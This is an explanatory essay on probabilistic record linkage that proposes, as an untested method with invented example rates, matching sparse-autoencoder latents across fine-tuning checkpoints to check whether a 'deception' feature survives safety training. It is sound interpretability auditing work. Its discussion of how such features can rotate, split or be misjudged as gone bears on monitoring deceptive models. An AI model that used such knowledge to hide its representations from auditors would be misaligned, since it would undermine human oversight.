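Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions about a pair: link, non-link and possible link. Possible links go to clerical review, where people inspect them by hand. Two kinds of error remain. The rule may link a non-match, with probability $\mu$, or declare a match to be a non-link, with probability $\lambda$. Someone fixes acceptable values for both, and these determine an upper threshold $T_\mu$ and a lower one $T_\lambda$:

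$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{link} & w(\gamma) \ge T_\mu \\ \text{possible link} & T_\lambda < w(\gamma) < T_\mu \\ \text{non-link} & w(\gamma) \le T_\lambda \end{cases}$$

Their theorem is that, among all rules with the same $\mu$ and $\lambda$, this one leaves the fewest pairs undecided.

To see why, think of $\mu$ as a budget. Putting an outcome $\gamma$ in the link class spends $u(\gamma)$ of the budget and settles a share $m(\gamma)$ of the true matches. To settle as many matches as possible, the rule should take outcomes in order of $m(\gamma)/u(\gamma)$, highest first, until the budget runs out. By the same reasoning it should choose non-links from the bottom of the list, because those outcomes settle the most non-matches for each match lost. Every pair gets exactly one of the three decisions, so

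$$P(\text{undecided} \mid \text{match}) = 1 - \lambda - P(\text{link} \mid \text{match})$$

$$P(\text{undecided} \mid \text{non-match}) = 1 - \mu - P(\text{non-link} \mid \text{non-match})$$

The ordering makes the last term in each line as large as it can be, and the undecided share is then as small as it can be among matches and non-matches alike. (If a budget runs out partway through an outcome, the rule has to divide the pairs with that outcome at random.)

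The theorem holds however rare matches are, because the argument doesn't use the prior odds. But the prior odds strongly affect what the error rates mean. In the example, suppose the hospital links pairs that agree on all three fields and reviews those that agree on two. It misses about 1.5% of the matches outright and has about 4,900 pairs to review. If it can't review those pairs and links them too, $\mu$ is still only 0.004%, but out of 100 million pairs that is about 3,900 false links, half of all the links made. If the hospital instead rejects the doubtful pairs, it loses a quarter of the true matches.

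In practice, people often don't derive thresholds from target error rates. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice subjective and describes analysts who set thresholds by inspecting pairs or by comparing measures of linkage quality at different cut-offs.

### Estimating m and u without labels

Someone with a large set of correctly linked pairs could count how often each field agrees, but usually nobody has such a set. Fellegi and Sunter offered two ways to estimate the probabilities without one. The first uses the frequencies of names and other values, together with known error rates. The second uses only the agreement patterns in the two files. With three fields, it solves for seven unknowns (three m-probabilities, three u-probabilities and the number of matches) from seven observable frequencies.

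The usual method today is expectation-maximization (EM), which Binette and Steorts credit to separate work by Winkler in 1988 and Jaro in 1989. It treats the pairs as a mixture of two groups. Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues (2017), in *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty*, write the mixture as

$$P(\gamma) = p \prod_k m_k^{\gamma_k}(1-m_k)^{1-\gamma_k} + (1-p)\prod_k u_k^{\gamma_k}(1-u_k)^{1-\gamma_k}$$

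where $p$ is the share of pairs that are matches. EM starts from rough guesses and alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability $g(\gamma)$ that a pair with each pattern is a match under the current guesses. The second re-estimates the parameters, counting each pair as a match to the degree $g(\gamma)$. If $n(\gamma)$ pairs have pattern $\gamma$, then

$$g(\gamma) = \frac{p\,m(\gamma)}{p\,m(\gamma) + (1-p)\,u(\gamma)}, \qquad m_k \leftarrow \frac{\sum_\gamma n(\gamma)\, g(\gamma)\, \gamma_k}{\sum_\gamma n(\gamma)\, g(\gamma)}$$

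The update for $u_k$ uses $1-g(\gamma)$ in place of $g(\gamma)$, and the new $p$ is the average of $g$ over all pairs. The steps repeat until the estimates converge.

EM can find the matches without labelled pairs because some fields agree together more often than they would by chance. In the example, surnames agree in 0.2% of all pairs, but in 68% of the pairs that agree on both birth year and postcode. If fields are independent within the matches and within the non-matches, only a hidden group of matches can explain that difference. The independence assumption makes the weights easy to add up, and EM also relies on it to find the matches.

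### Comparing only plausible pairs

Newcombe and colleagues had about 3.9 billion possible pairs of births and marriages. At one comparison every three seconds, their computer would have taken some 370 years to compare them all, so they compared a birth with a marriage only if the two records had the same Soundex codes for the husband's surname and the wife's maiden name. Soundex is a phonetic code that keeps the first letter of a name and turns the rest into three digits, so many variant spellings share a code. Nearly 80% of the couples in the marriage file had a combination of codes that no other couple shared, and few births had more than one or two candidate marriages.

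Blocking treats any pair of records that disagrees on the blocking field as a non-link without comparing the other fields, however well they agree. Fellegi and Sunter show that this lowers the false-link rate $\mu$ and raises the false-non-link rate $\lambda$. The increase in $\lambda$ equals the total m-probability of the excluded patterns that would otherwise have been links or possible links.

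In the Canadian results, the procedure found 98.3% of the true pairs, and 0.7% of its links were false. It missed the other 1.7% of true pairs, nearly all of them (1.6 percentage points) because the spellings differed so much that the codes disagreed. In a sample of about 2,170 true pairs with ages on record, scoring lost only one pair and produced four false links.

A good blocking field therefore has very few errors and, ideally, many different values. In the hospital example, blocking on birth year would cut the comparisons about 80-fold and lose 2% of matches, while blocking on postcode would cut them about 1,000-fold but lose 20%. The hospital could also run both and pool the results. It would then lose only the matches that disagree on both fields, which is 0.4% of them if the errors are independent. Newcombe and colleagues calculated that re-sorting their files to ignore one code at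 a time would reduce their blocking losses from 1.6% to about 0.16%, but decided it wasn't worth the computer time.

### One partner each

The Fellegi-Sunter rule classifies each pair of records separately. If two tax records both resemble one hospital record, the rule can link both to it, even when each file lists each person only once.

Jaro's remedy was to choose the set of pairs with the largest total weight, allowing each record at most one partner, and then apply the threshold. The Hungarian algorithm solves this assignment problem, and Stecher and colleagues used it to pair latents by correlation. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, proved that the assignment is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the whole matching if the comparison vectors are independent given the true matching.

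That estimate doesn't account for how rare matches are, so it accepts any pair with a positive weight if neither record is better used in another pair. In the hospital example, a pair that agrees only on surname has a weight of +0.9 but only about one chance in 13,000 of being a match. The threshold applied afterwards has to remove such pairs. When several candidates have the same weight, the assignment also picks one arbitrarily, even though it might be better to leave the record undecided.

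The one-to-one constraint also undermines the optimality theorem, which concerns decisions about a pair that depend only on that pair's comparison vector. If each person has at most one record per file, whether $A_1$ matches $B_1$ also depends on how well $A_1$ matches $B_2$, and Sadinle argues that the rule's guarantee no longer applies.

### When fields err together

The assumption that fields are independent fails in ordinary data. Fellegi gives the example of given name and sex. Two records that agree on a female given name will nearly always agree on sex too, so adding both weights counts the same evidence twice. The simplest fix is to merge the two fields into one.

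Families cause a similar problem. With the invented u-probabilities above, about 200 non-matching pairs should agree on both surname and postcode. But if each hospital patient has, on average, one relative in the tax file with the same surname and postcode, there would be at least 5,000 such pairs, which is 25 times as many. If the relatives' birth years usually differ, the chance that a pair agreeing only on surname and postcode is a match is about 1%, rather than the 24% in the table.

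Fellegi and Sunter knew that dependence could badly distort the estimates of $m$ and $u$, but they believed the linkage itself would be quite robust if the files held enough identifying information. Later evidence broadly supports this view, including the condition. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields distinguished people poorly but made little difference when they distinguished people well. *CVPL* (2026), which covers the risk of re-identifying people in privacy-protected data, reports a much worse case. Publishers of such data blur individual values but deliberately preserve the correlations between fields. On such data, the Fellegi-Sunter method had a linkage rate of 93%, but only 13% of its links were correct.

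### When few people are in both files

EM will divide the pairs into two groups even if the files have no one in common. If there are few matches, the best-fitting groups may correspond poorly to matches and non-matches. According to Sadinle, Winkler found at the US Census Bureau that the mixture model works well when matches make up more than 5% of pairs, the two groups are well separated, typing errors are rare, and some fields can compensate for errors in others.

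Sadinle tested this on synthetic files of 500 records each, with four fields: given name, family name, age group and occupation. Either all, half or a tenth of the people were in both files, and each record had errors in one, two or three fields. There were 100 pairs of files for each combination. The mixture model, with Jaro's assignment step, did very well when the overlap was large. As the overlap shrank, a growing proportion of its links were false. What it had separated out was a group of pairs that disagreed on nearly everything, and it treated the rest as matches. (Even with complete overlap, matches were only 0.2% of the pairs in this test, so Winkler's 5% is not a sharp limit.)

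Allowing pairs to be left undecided hardly helped, even with a nominal $\mu$ of 0.0025. With 10% overlap there are 50 matches and almost 250,000 non-matches, so even this low rate would allow about 625 false links before the one-to-one step.

Sadinle's alternative keeps the same field weights but estimates the whole matching at once. Each record in the smaller file has either one partner in the larger file or none, and no two records can share a partner. The prior distribution first covers how many records have partners, then treats all matchings of a given size as equally likely. A sampling algorithm alternates between drawing values of $m$ and $u$ given the current matching, and drawing a new partner for each record in turn. For record $j$, the probability of each available partner $i$ is proportional to $m(\gamma_{ij})/u(\gamma_{ij})$, and the probability of having no partner is proportional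 to

$$(n_1 - n_{12})\,\frac{n_2 - n_{12} - 1 + \beta}{n_{12} + \alpha}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the larger and smaller files, $n_{12}$ is the number of other records that currently have partners, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe prior beliefs about the overlap (both equal 1 if there are none). With 500 records in each file, the formula gives about 5.5 when there are 450 current matches and about 3,970 when there are 50. The evidence for a link therefore has to be some 700 times stronger with 50 current matches than with 450.

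After many rounds, the share of samples in which two records are partners estimates the probability that they match. If a false link and a missed match carry equal losses, and choosing the wrong partner when a right one exists carries twice that loss, the best decision is to link pairs whose probability exceeds one half. If the loss for leaving a record undecided is a tenth of the loss for a missed match, the probability must exceed 90% to justify a link, and the threshold is higher if there are rival candidates.

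In the simulations this method was far more accurate at low overlap, though its accuracy also fell as errors increased. The prior on the number of matches made the difference. When Sadinle kept the one-to-one constraint but made every possible matching equally likely in advance, the method performed almost exactly like the mixture model. *FlexRL* (2026), a software package, also samples whole linkages, as one step of a version of EM, and processes only candidate pairs to save memory.

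Sadinle then applied both methods to two lists of civilians killed in El Salvador's civil war, with 4,420 and 1,324 records. The mixture model with the assignment step linked 1,164 records in the shorter list. The Bayesian method linked 187 and gave a 90% probability that the true overlap was between 227 and 256. When allowed to leave records undecided, it linked 136 and left 169 for people to check.

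The true matches in these lists are unknown, but we can judge whether the parameter estimates are plausible. The mixture model estimated that two records of the same victim had the same given name only 1.5% of the time. The Bayesian estimate was 69%, which is much easier to believe. But the Bayesian model still assumes that fields are independent, and these lists include families who died together on the same day in the same place. Their records can agree on every field except given name.

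## How would that method match features across checkpoints?

An auditor can apply record linkage to a model update by treating each latent as a record, and the old and new dictionaries as two files with no shared identity numbers. No published study appears to have used Fellegi-Sunter weights this way. The procedure below is a new, untested combination of the two literatures, and the rates in its worked example are invented.

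The closest precedent comes from neuroscience. Electrodes implanted in a mouse's brain can record hundreds of neurons every day, but nothing in the recordings identifies a neuron from one day to the next. *Tracking neurons across days with high-density probes* (van Beest, Bimbard and colleagues, 2024) describes UnitMatch, a program that compares pairs of neurons on six similarity scores computed from the shape and location of each neuron's electrical spike. A naive Bayes classifier combines the scores into a match probability, treating them as independent. This is essentially the Fellegi-Sunter calculation with graded scores in place of fields that agree or disagree.

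UnitMatch learns from pairs of neurons when it is already fairly clear whether they match. Matches come from the two halves of a single recording, where other software has already labelled the neurons, and non-matches are different neurons less than 50 micrometres apart. Because electrodes drift, the same neuron can get lower scores across days than within a day, and the program corrects for this. It typically matched 42% of neurons across consecutive days. When researchers reinserted the probe daily, leaving almost no chance of recording the same neurons again, UnitMatch matched about 2%.

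Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) come closest to using that method on features of a trained network. In *TRAIL-UKB*, they trained three dictionaries on one frozen model of medical histories and matched latents on several fields at once, including decoder similarity, overlap in activations, and agreement between simple rules that predict when each latent fires. The model never changed, so they didn't have to allow for an update.

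### Choosing the fields

An auditor could compare latents on at least six fields:

| Field | What the auditor compares | What fine-tuning can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | Cosine similarity of the two vectors | Rotate it, even if the latent fires on the same text |
| Firing pattern | Correlation of activations on fixed text | Add or remove cases, or move the response to another token |
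| Top-activating text | Overlap between the passages that activate each latent most | Reorder the list |
| Tokens promoted | Overlap between the next tokens that each direction makes likelier | Change the direction or the weights that read it |
| Written explanation | Whether two descriptions, written separately, mean the same thing | Little, unless the latent's meaning changes |
| Effect of ablation | Change in the model's output after deleting each latent | Weaken or reverse it, sometimes on purpose |

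How far directions rotate depends on the layer and the data. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied stage-wise diffing to an existing version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to handle images. The dictionaries' decoder directions stayed close to the originals in every layer after training only on text tokens, but rotated a lot in the early layers after training on image tokens. An auditor who used the same m-probability for decoder cosine for every layer and dataset would get at least one of these cases wrong. Barez and colleagues warn that such drift can produce false differences in comparisons of two models.

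Two latents can also have very different directions and still be closely related. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where one latent from the residual stream and one from the MLP step together predict a latent in the next layer. Deleting the MLP latent had a strong effect in 38,125 cases. In 88% of those, both input latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the latent they predicted. These comparisons are between layers, not checkpoints, so they are not direct evidence about $m$, but they are a reason not to discard a candidate on cosine similarity alone.

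Firing patterns may change more than the model's raw activations suggest. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied a frozen dictionary to each resulting model. After 2,000 examples of safety training, the layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, but the latent activations had a similarity of only 0.71. In layer 7, the similarity for latent activations was 0.90. The 0.71 figure is a warning rather than an estimate of $m$, because part of the drop could come from rotation and a newly trained dictionary might recover some of these firing patterns.

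Matching on two different fields can give a latent different partners, and an auditor who keeps both fields can see such conflicts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched latents between two dictionaries by decoder direction and, separately, by encoder direction. Most closely matched latents got the same partner both ways, but a smaller group did not. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg looked for latents from a 4,096-latent dictionary in five larger dictionaries of the same text-embedding model. With a threshold of 0.7, they found 73% of the latents in all five by decoder cosine and 60% by firing correlation.

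Written explanations are less precise. Stecher and colleagues had a second language model label 20 latents without seeing the first model's labels, and the two agreed on the concept for 18. Both models saw the same top tokens for each latent, so the m-probability of this field is probably at most about 90%. A vague label such as "legal language" could also fit dozens of different latents, which raises $u$.

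The auditor may want to leave the effect of ablation out of the match. Van Beest and colleagues excluded all information about how neurons respond to stimuli, because they wanted to test whether learning changes those responses. An auditor testing whether a deception feature is still in use has the same reason to exclude the effect of ablation. If the match requires a similar effect on behaviour, a representation that survived but no longer affects anything will tend to have no match, and the auditor will report it as gone rather than unused. It is safer to match on the other fields first and test the effect of ablation afterwards.

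The auditor also has to choose which latents to consider as candidates. Searching only the old feature's layer is a form of blocking, and it misses any feature that moves to another layer. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) tracked features in image models by correlation and found that some migrate between layers during training. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is when developers fine-tune a language model. Searching three layers instead of one triples the candidates, so a match needs about 1.6 more units of match weight. That is a small increase if there is a real chance of migration.

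### Where m and u could come from

The u-probabilities are easy to estimate. Two dictionaries of 65,536 latents each have 4.3 billion possible pairs, and if every old latent has one successor, only one pair in 65,536 is a match. Almost any random pair is therefore a non-match, so the auditor can draw random pairs and count how often each field agrees.

For decoder cosine, the rate at which non-matching latents agree has to be counted, because calculating it from geometry would give much too low a figure. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosine similarities with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so a value of 0.7 would essentially never occur by chance. Non-matching latents that agree on direction do so because they are related, just as family members share a surname and address.

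Some latents have many more related latents than others, so the auditor can compare the old deception latent with all the others in its own dictionary. These are non-matches by construction, apart from a few duplicates and fragments of the same feature. If 13 of the other 65,535 latents pass the firing threshold, $u$ is about 0.0002 for this latent. Agreement then counts for more when a latent has few related latents, just as agreement on a rare surname counts for more than agreement on a common one.

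Estimating $m$ is harder because it requires pairs that truly match. One option is to train two dictionaries on the same unchanged model, but the auditor still has to work out which of their latents correspond. If the auditor pairs latents by firing correlation, the estimate is circular because the pairs were chosen for their high correlations. It is better to find pairs using the other fields and then check how often the firing patterns agree, although the sample will still over-represent features that are easy to match.

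Planted features avoid the circularity. The auditor trains a known quirk into a model, applies a second update that should leave it alone, and confirms by steering that the quirk is still there. Any failure to match it is then an error. Planted features may be unusually strong or distinct, though, which would make the estimate of $m$ too high.

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, used small artificial datasets with known features to test a common way of scoring dictionaries. This method counts a feature as recovered if some latent's cosine similarity with it passes a threshold. For 55% of the features, the result changed across three random seeds, even though the average best cosine similarity moved by no more than 0.0054. We don't know whether real language models behave like this, but it suggests that a single cut-off can make a stable measurement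 look erratic. Using three or four levels of agreement per field would reduce the problem.

Neurons are a third source of estimates because their indices survive fine-tuning. The auditor can compare each neuron's output vector and firing pattern before and after the update without a dictionary. This measures how much the update itself changes the neurons, while repeat dictionaries measure the noise that dictionary training adds. If directions agree for 60% of matches between repeat dictionaries and for 80% of neurons across the update, a first guess for $m$ would be $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, assuming the two kinds of change are independent. This is only a rough guess because a neuron can keep its index but change its meaning.

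### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to find which of 65,536 new latents is the successor of latent 4,012, the deception latent from before safety training. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses three fields that each either agree or disagree, and all the rates are invented.

| Field | $m$ | $u$ | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.6 | 0.0001 | +12.55 | −1.32 |
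| Firing correlation | 0.7 | 0.001 | +9.45 | −1.74 |
| Explanation | 0.8 | 0.01 | +6.32 | −2.31 |

If exactly one of the new latents is the successor, the prior odds for any particular candidate are 1 to 65,535, or −16 bits. A candidate that agrees on all three fields has a match weight of 28.3 bits, which brings the total to about 12 bits, or odds of about 5,000 to 1 in its favour.

Now suppose safety training rotated the decoder direction but left the other two fields alone. The total is

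$$-1.32 + 9.45 + 6.32 - 16 \approx -1.5$$

so the chance of a match is about 25%. The table below gives the expected numbers for 100 surviving features, each with its own 65,536 candidates.

| Fields that agree | Bits after the handicap | True successors | Non-matching candidates | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +12.3 | 33.6 | 0.007 | 99.98% |
| Direction and firing | +3.7 | 8.4 | 0.6 | 93% |
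| Direction and explanation | +1.1 | 14.4 | 6.5 | 69% |
| Firing and explanation | −1.5 | 22.4 | 65.5 | 25% |
| One or none | below −7 | 21.2 | 6.6 million | under 1% |

Matching by decoder cosine alone would lose 40 of the 100 successors. Suppose the auditor instead links pairs with at least a 99% chance of a match, sends those between 1% and 99% to clerical review, and rejects the rest. This links about 34 successors, sends 45 to review and still misses 21. The rotated deception feature goes to review because its 25% chance of a match is far too high for the auditor to call the feature gone.

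Comparing one more field could settle the case. The effect of ablating each feature is a reasonable choice if the auditor is asking only whether the feature is still represented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching features have similar effects 70% of the time ($m$ = 0.7) and non-matching features do 1% of the time ($u$ = 0.01). A similar effect would then raise the chance of a match from 25% to 96%, and a different effect would lower it to 9%.

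The 16-unit handicap is also based on the assumption that the feature has a successor. If the auditor thinks there is only a 50% chance that the feature survived, the handicap grows by one unit and the chance of a match falls from 25% to 15%, but the pair still needs review.

### The exception feature that went missing

In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer language model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and a second copy on simple children's stories, then merged the two copies into a fourth model. They trained a separate dictionary of 16,384 latents on each of the four models.

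For each old latent, the researchers looked for a new latent whose activations correlated with it by more than 80% over 3 million tokens. They counted the feature as persisting if they found one and as having disappeared otherwise. They chose the threshold after several rounds of inspecting pairs by hand. Only 959 latents from the original dictionary, about 6%, persisted into either fine-tuned model.

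One latent that persisted fires on variable assignments, such as the equals sign in a line of code. Its counterparts in the four models had an average correlation of 85%, just above the threshold. A latent that fires on "except" clauses in Python's exception handling did not pass. Its best candidate in the Lua model, latent 14,322, also responds to "except" but is much more active on other tokens, and the correlation was 41%. Horn and Elliott concluded that the exception feature had disappeared.

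That conclusion may be right, since a model that trains only on Lua has little use for Python's exceptions. But under an 80% threshold, a correlation of 41% counts the same as zero, even though two unrelated latents would rarely reach 41% over millions of tokens. The correlation could also be this weak if the exception feature had merged into a broader one. If a new latent fires equally strongly on all the old latent's tokens and on seven times as many others, the correlation between the two is about $\sqrt{1/8} \approx 0.35$.

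A two-threshold rule would have sent this pair to review. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a correlation between 30% and 80% occurs for 35% of matches and 0.09% of non-matches. This adds 8.6 units. With 16,384 candidates the handicap is 14 units, so the chance of a match based on firing alone is about 2%. If the auditor also counts the shared response to "except" as agreement between explanations, the chance rises to about 65%. Both are within the review range used above. A reviewer could then delete latent 14,322 while the Lua model reads Python code and check whether its predictions around "except" get worse.

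Review would probably not recover most of the other latents that disappeared. Some of those losses are surely real, and some come from the dictionaries. Without a second dictionary of the original model for comparison, the 6% figure doesn't show how many are of each kind.

### Where features differ from people

The worked example adds the three weights as if the fields were independent, but they aren't. A language model writes a latent's explanation from the text that most activates that latent, so the explanation, the top-activating text and the firing pattern are partly the same evidence. The tokens a latent promotes likewise depend on its decoder direction.

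Double counting can have a large effect. Suppose that when firing patterns agree, explanations also agree for 90% of matches and 50% of non-matches. Agreement on the explanation then adds 0.8 units instead of 6.3. The rotated deception latent's chance of being a match drops from 25% to under 1%, and the procedure rejects it without review. Double counting can also make a pair's score too low, because the procedure penalises the pair twice when one real change makes both the firing pattern and the explanation disagree.

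*Analysis of Linked Files* mentions log-linear models as one way to allow for dependent fields. Often an auditor can more simply count how often each whole pattern occurs among non-matching pairs, instead of multiplying separate u-probabilities. Three fields with three levels each produce only 27 patterns, and there are billions of non-matching pairs to count. Counting patterns among matches is harder because fewer matches are known.

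Splitting causes a different problem, because a feature can easily have several latents in one dictionary, while a person usually has only one record in each file. In a 512-latent dictionary, Peng and colleagues found a latent for the prefix "a" that fired on 96% of their "ab" examples and 88% of their "ap" examples. In a dictionary four times the size, the closest latent fired on only 24% of the "ab" examples and 34% of the "ap" examples, and separate latents for "ab" and "ap" fired on most of the rest. A latent for the whole prefix reappeared in much larger dictionaries. The split also disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at once. An auditor should therefore give both dictionaries the same size and sparsity, although this won't prevent every split.

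Antal and colleagues join all latents that match strongly and treat each connected cluster as a unit, so a latent can have more than one match. This allows for splits and merges, but a long chain of matches could connect latents that have little in common.

The auditor could also compare the old latent with the sum of several new ones. If a deception latent splits evenly into latents for fraud, white lies and bluffing, their sum could have a correlation near 1 with the old latent, compared with 0.58 for each alone. But there are about 47 trillion ways to choose three latents from 65,536, which raises the handicap from 16 units to 45. The auditor would therefore need to limit the search, for instance to latents that fire mostly on text where the old one fired.

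It is less clear how to match features that change by degrees. Two hospital records either belong to the same person or they don't, so a 25% chance of a match reflects only missing information. But a feature might have narrowed from deception in general to financial fraud, and further evidence could describe that change exactly without settling whether it is still the same feature. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as a match, for example that a successor must respond to at least half of the deceptive passages in a fixed test set. Reviewers also need categories such as "narrowed" and "merged", because a choice between only "same" and "gone" would hide how the feature changed.

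Finally, an m-probability from an unchanged model is too high for a fine-tuned one, probably by the most for the features an auditor cares about. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of latents, which were tied to the ability being trained. If safety training works the same way, a deception latent may well change more than the average latent, so an average $m$ would not fit it.

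*FlexRL* presents a record linkage method that lets the probability of agreement on a field such as postcode fall as the time between two records grows. In simulated files where one of four fields changed over time, modelling the change raised the share of true links found from 44% to 57%, while the share of false links stayed at 18%. For features, the m-probability for decoder cosine could fall with the number of fine-tuning steps $t$, perhaps as $m(t) = m_0 e^{-ct}$. *FlexRL* can separate recording mistakes from real changes only if enough linked pairs have time gaps near zero. Repeat dictionaries of one unchanged model would supply such pairs and fix $m_0$, and checkpoints saved during fine-tuning would help to estimate $c$.

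In the worked example, suppose the true m-probability for decoder cosine after safety training is 0.2 instead of 0.6. Disagreement on direction then lowers the match weight by only 0.3 units, and the probability that the rotated deception latent is a match rises from 25% to 41%. With the same thresholds, the procedure rejects the true successors of 36 out of 100 surviving features, compared with the 21 that the auditor would expect from tests on an unchanged model.

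## How can matching errors be counted when the true matches are unknown?

An auditor whose m-probabilities are wrong can't directly detect the extra missed matches, because nobody has a list of the true successors. Statistical offices have the same problem when they link files of millions of people, and statisticians have found several ways to estimate how often the links are wrong. The adaptations of these methods to features below are proposals that no published study appears to have tested.

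### Why a tiny false-positive rate means little

A linkage procedure sorts pairs into true links (TP), false links (FP), missed matches (FN) and correct non-links (TN). Four rates follow from these counts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{false-link rate} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{missed-match rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Here, the false-link rate, also called the false discovery rate, is the share of links that are wrong. It differs from the false-positive rate, Fellegi and Sunter's $\mu$, which divides the number of false links by the number of non-matching pairs.

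As in the hospital example, the share of links that are wrong can differ enormously from the false-positive rate. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, compared two administrative files with 23.9 million people in both. They selected every pair that agreed on year and month of birth and on the start of the phonetic codes for surname and city. An identity number, used only for checking, showed that 20.1 million of the 99.1 million selected pairs were true matches and 78.9 million were false. If all the selected pairs were linked, 80% of the links would be wrong and 15.8% of the true matches would still be missed. Yet the false-positive rate would be only about 0.000014%, because it divides the number of false links by all 571 trillion non-matching pairs.

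If two dictionaries each have 65,536 latents and every old latent gets one correct link and one false link, half the links are wrong. The false-positive rate is still only 0.0015%, because almost all possible pairs are non-matches. An auditor's report of 99.99% accuracy over all pairs is therefore almost no evidence that the links are correct.

### Reading error rates off the fitted model

The easiest estimate uses the match probabilities that the procedure already produces. A link with a 93% chance of being a match counts as 0.07 of a false link, and summing these fractions over all links gives the expected number of false links. Summing the match probabilities of the rejected pairs gives the expected number of missed matches. Both estimates are reliable only if the match probabilities are accurate.

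Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) checked such estimates in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, using two surveys for which they knew the true matches. The first was an Italian household survey from 2016 and 2020, with about 6,400 people in both files, which they linked on sex, birth year, region, marital status and education. With fastLink, a program that estimates $m$ and $u$ by EM, 70% of the links were false, but the program's own probabilities implied about 13%. With *FlexRL*, 42% were false and the probabilities implied 32%. On an American survey of older people, *FlexRL*'s probabilities implied that 29% of its links were false, when only about 10% were. Because the estimates can be too high or too low, an analyst can't correct them by always adding a safety margin.

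Dependence between fields is one cause of inaccurate error estimates. Dasylva and colleagues simulated 32,000 people with 15 yes-or-no fields. When the fields were independent, a model that assumed independence estimated the number of false links per record to within 2.5%. When the fields and their errors were correlated, the same model underestimated it by 28%, even though it used all one billion pairs and was given the true share of matches. The fields that describe a latent are dependent too, so this kind of estimate is likely to do badly on features.

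### Calibrating scores on pairs with known answers

Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, proposed a way to estimate the false-link rate at any cut-off without treating the weights as probabilities. The method only requires that the weights tend to be higher for matches than for non-matches.

The analyst starts with pairs whose true status is known, usually from clerical review, and finds a transformation that makes the scores of each group follow roughly a bell curve. The next step is to fit a mixture of two such curves to the scores in the new linkage. If $\pi$ is the share of candidate links that are true, and $S_T(c)$ and $S_F(c)$ are the shares of the true and false curves above a cut-off $c$, then

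$$\text{false-link rate}(c) = \frac{(1-\pi)\,S_F(c)}{\pi\,S_T(c) + (1-\pi)\,S_F(c)}$$

In an invented example, 90% of candidate matches are true. True matches have an average score of 20 and false ones an average of 10, both with a standard deviation of 3. A cut-off of 13 gives a false-link rate of 1.7%, and lowering it to 10 raises the rate to 5.3%. Double counting shifts the curves but does no other harm, because the analyst fits the curves to the scores as they are.

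*Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System* (Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas, 2014) describes how the US Census Bureau counted false matches without reviewers. Bureau researchers took records whose Social Security numbers had already been verified, removed the numbers, and ran the records through the ordinary matching procedure. They counted a false link whenever the procedure assigned a different person's identifier. The bureau verifies a number only if the name and date of birth agree well enough, so the test leaves out some of the people who are hardest to match.

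Neurons keep their indices through fine-tuning, so auditors can use them to measure matching errors on the real update. They could hide the indices, match old neurons to new ones by output direction, firing pattern and explanation, and then use the indices to count false links and missed matches. Neurons may well be easier to match than latents because they don't depend on dictionary training, so this test would probably underestimate the error rates for latents.

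The calibration itself is riskier for features. Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes and cut-off*, note that the method depends on good training pairs and can fail when the scores of either group have several peaks. The scores of true successors are likely to have several. In the worked example above, features that kept their direction scored far higher than those that rotated, so a single curve fitted to both would describe neither well.

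### Counting how many links each record receives

Another approach requires only the number of links each record receives before any one-to-one step removes some of them, so it needs no reviewed pairs.

Suppose everyone in one file also appears in the other. A record gets its one true link with probability $p$, and it also gets a random number of false links, $\lambda$ on average. If false links are individually rare and independent, the total follows a Bernoulli variable plus a Poisson variable, so

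$$\text{mean} = p + \lambda, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p) + \lambda, \qquad \text{mean} - \text{variance} = p^2$$

If all links were accidental, the number of links per record would have a variance equal to its mean. True links lower the variance relative to the mean because each record can have only one. The mean exceeds the variance by $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the procedure finds a record's true match. If records have 1.3 links on average with a variance of 0.66, then $p = \sqrt{1.3 - 0.66} = 0.8$, and the average number of false links per record is $\lambda = 1.3 - 0.8 = 0.5$. The procedure therefore misses 20% of matches, and 0.5/1.3, or 38%, of its links are false.

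This simple version fails when some records get more false links than others. Suppose $p$ is 0.8, but half the people have common names and get two false links on average, while the other half get none. The mean is then 1.8 and the variance 2.16, and no value of $p$ fits. Dasylva and colleagues therefore divide the records into classes, each with its own $p$ and $\lambda$, and estimate them all by EM. They tested this on the two administrative files by counting the selected partners of 895 sampled people. Without checking whether any particular pair was a match, they estimated a missed-match rate of 13.5–15.0%, depending on the number of classes, against the true 15.8%. The version favoured by their statistical test gave a 95% interval of 9.5–16.2% for this rate and implied that about 79% of the selected pairs were false, against the true 80%.

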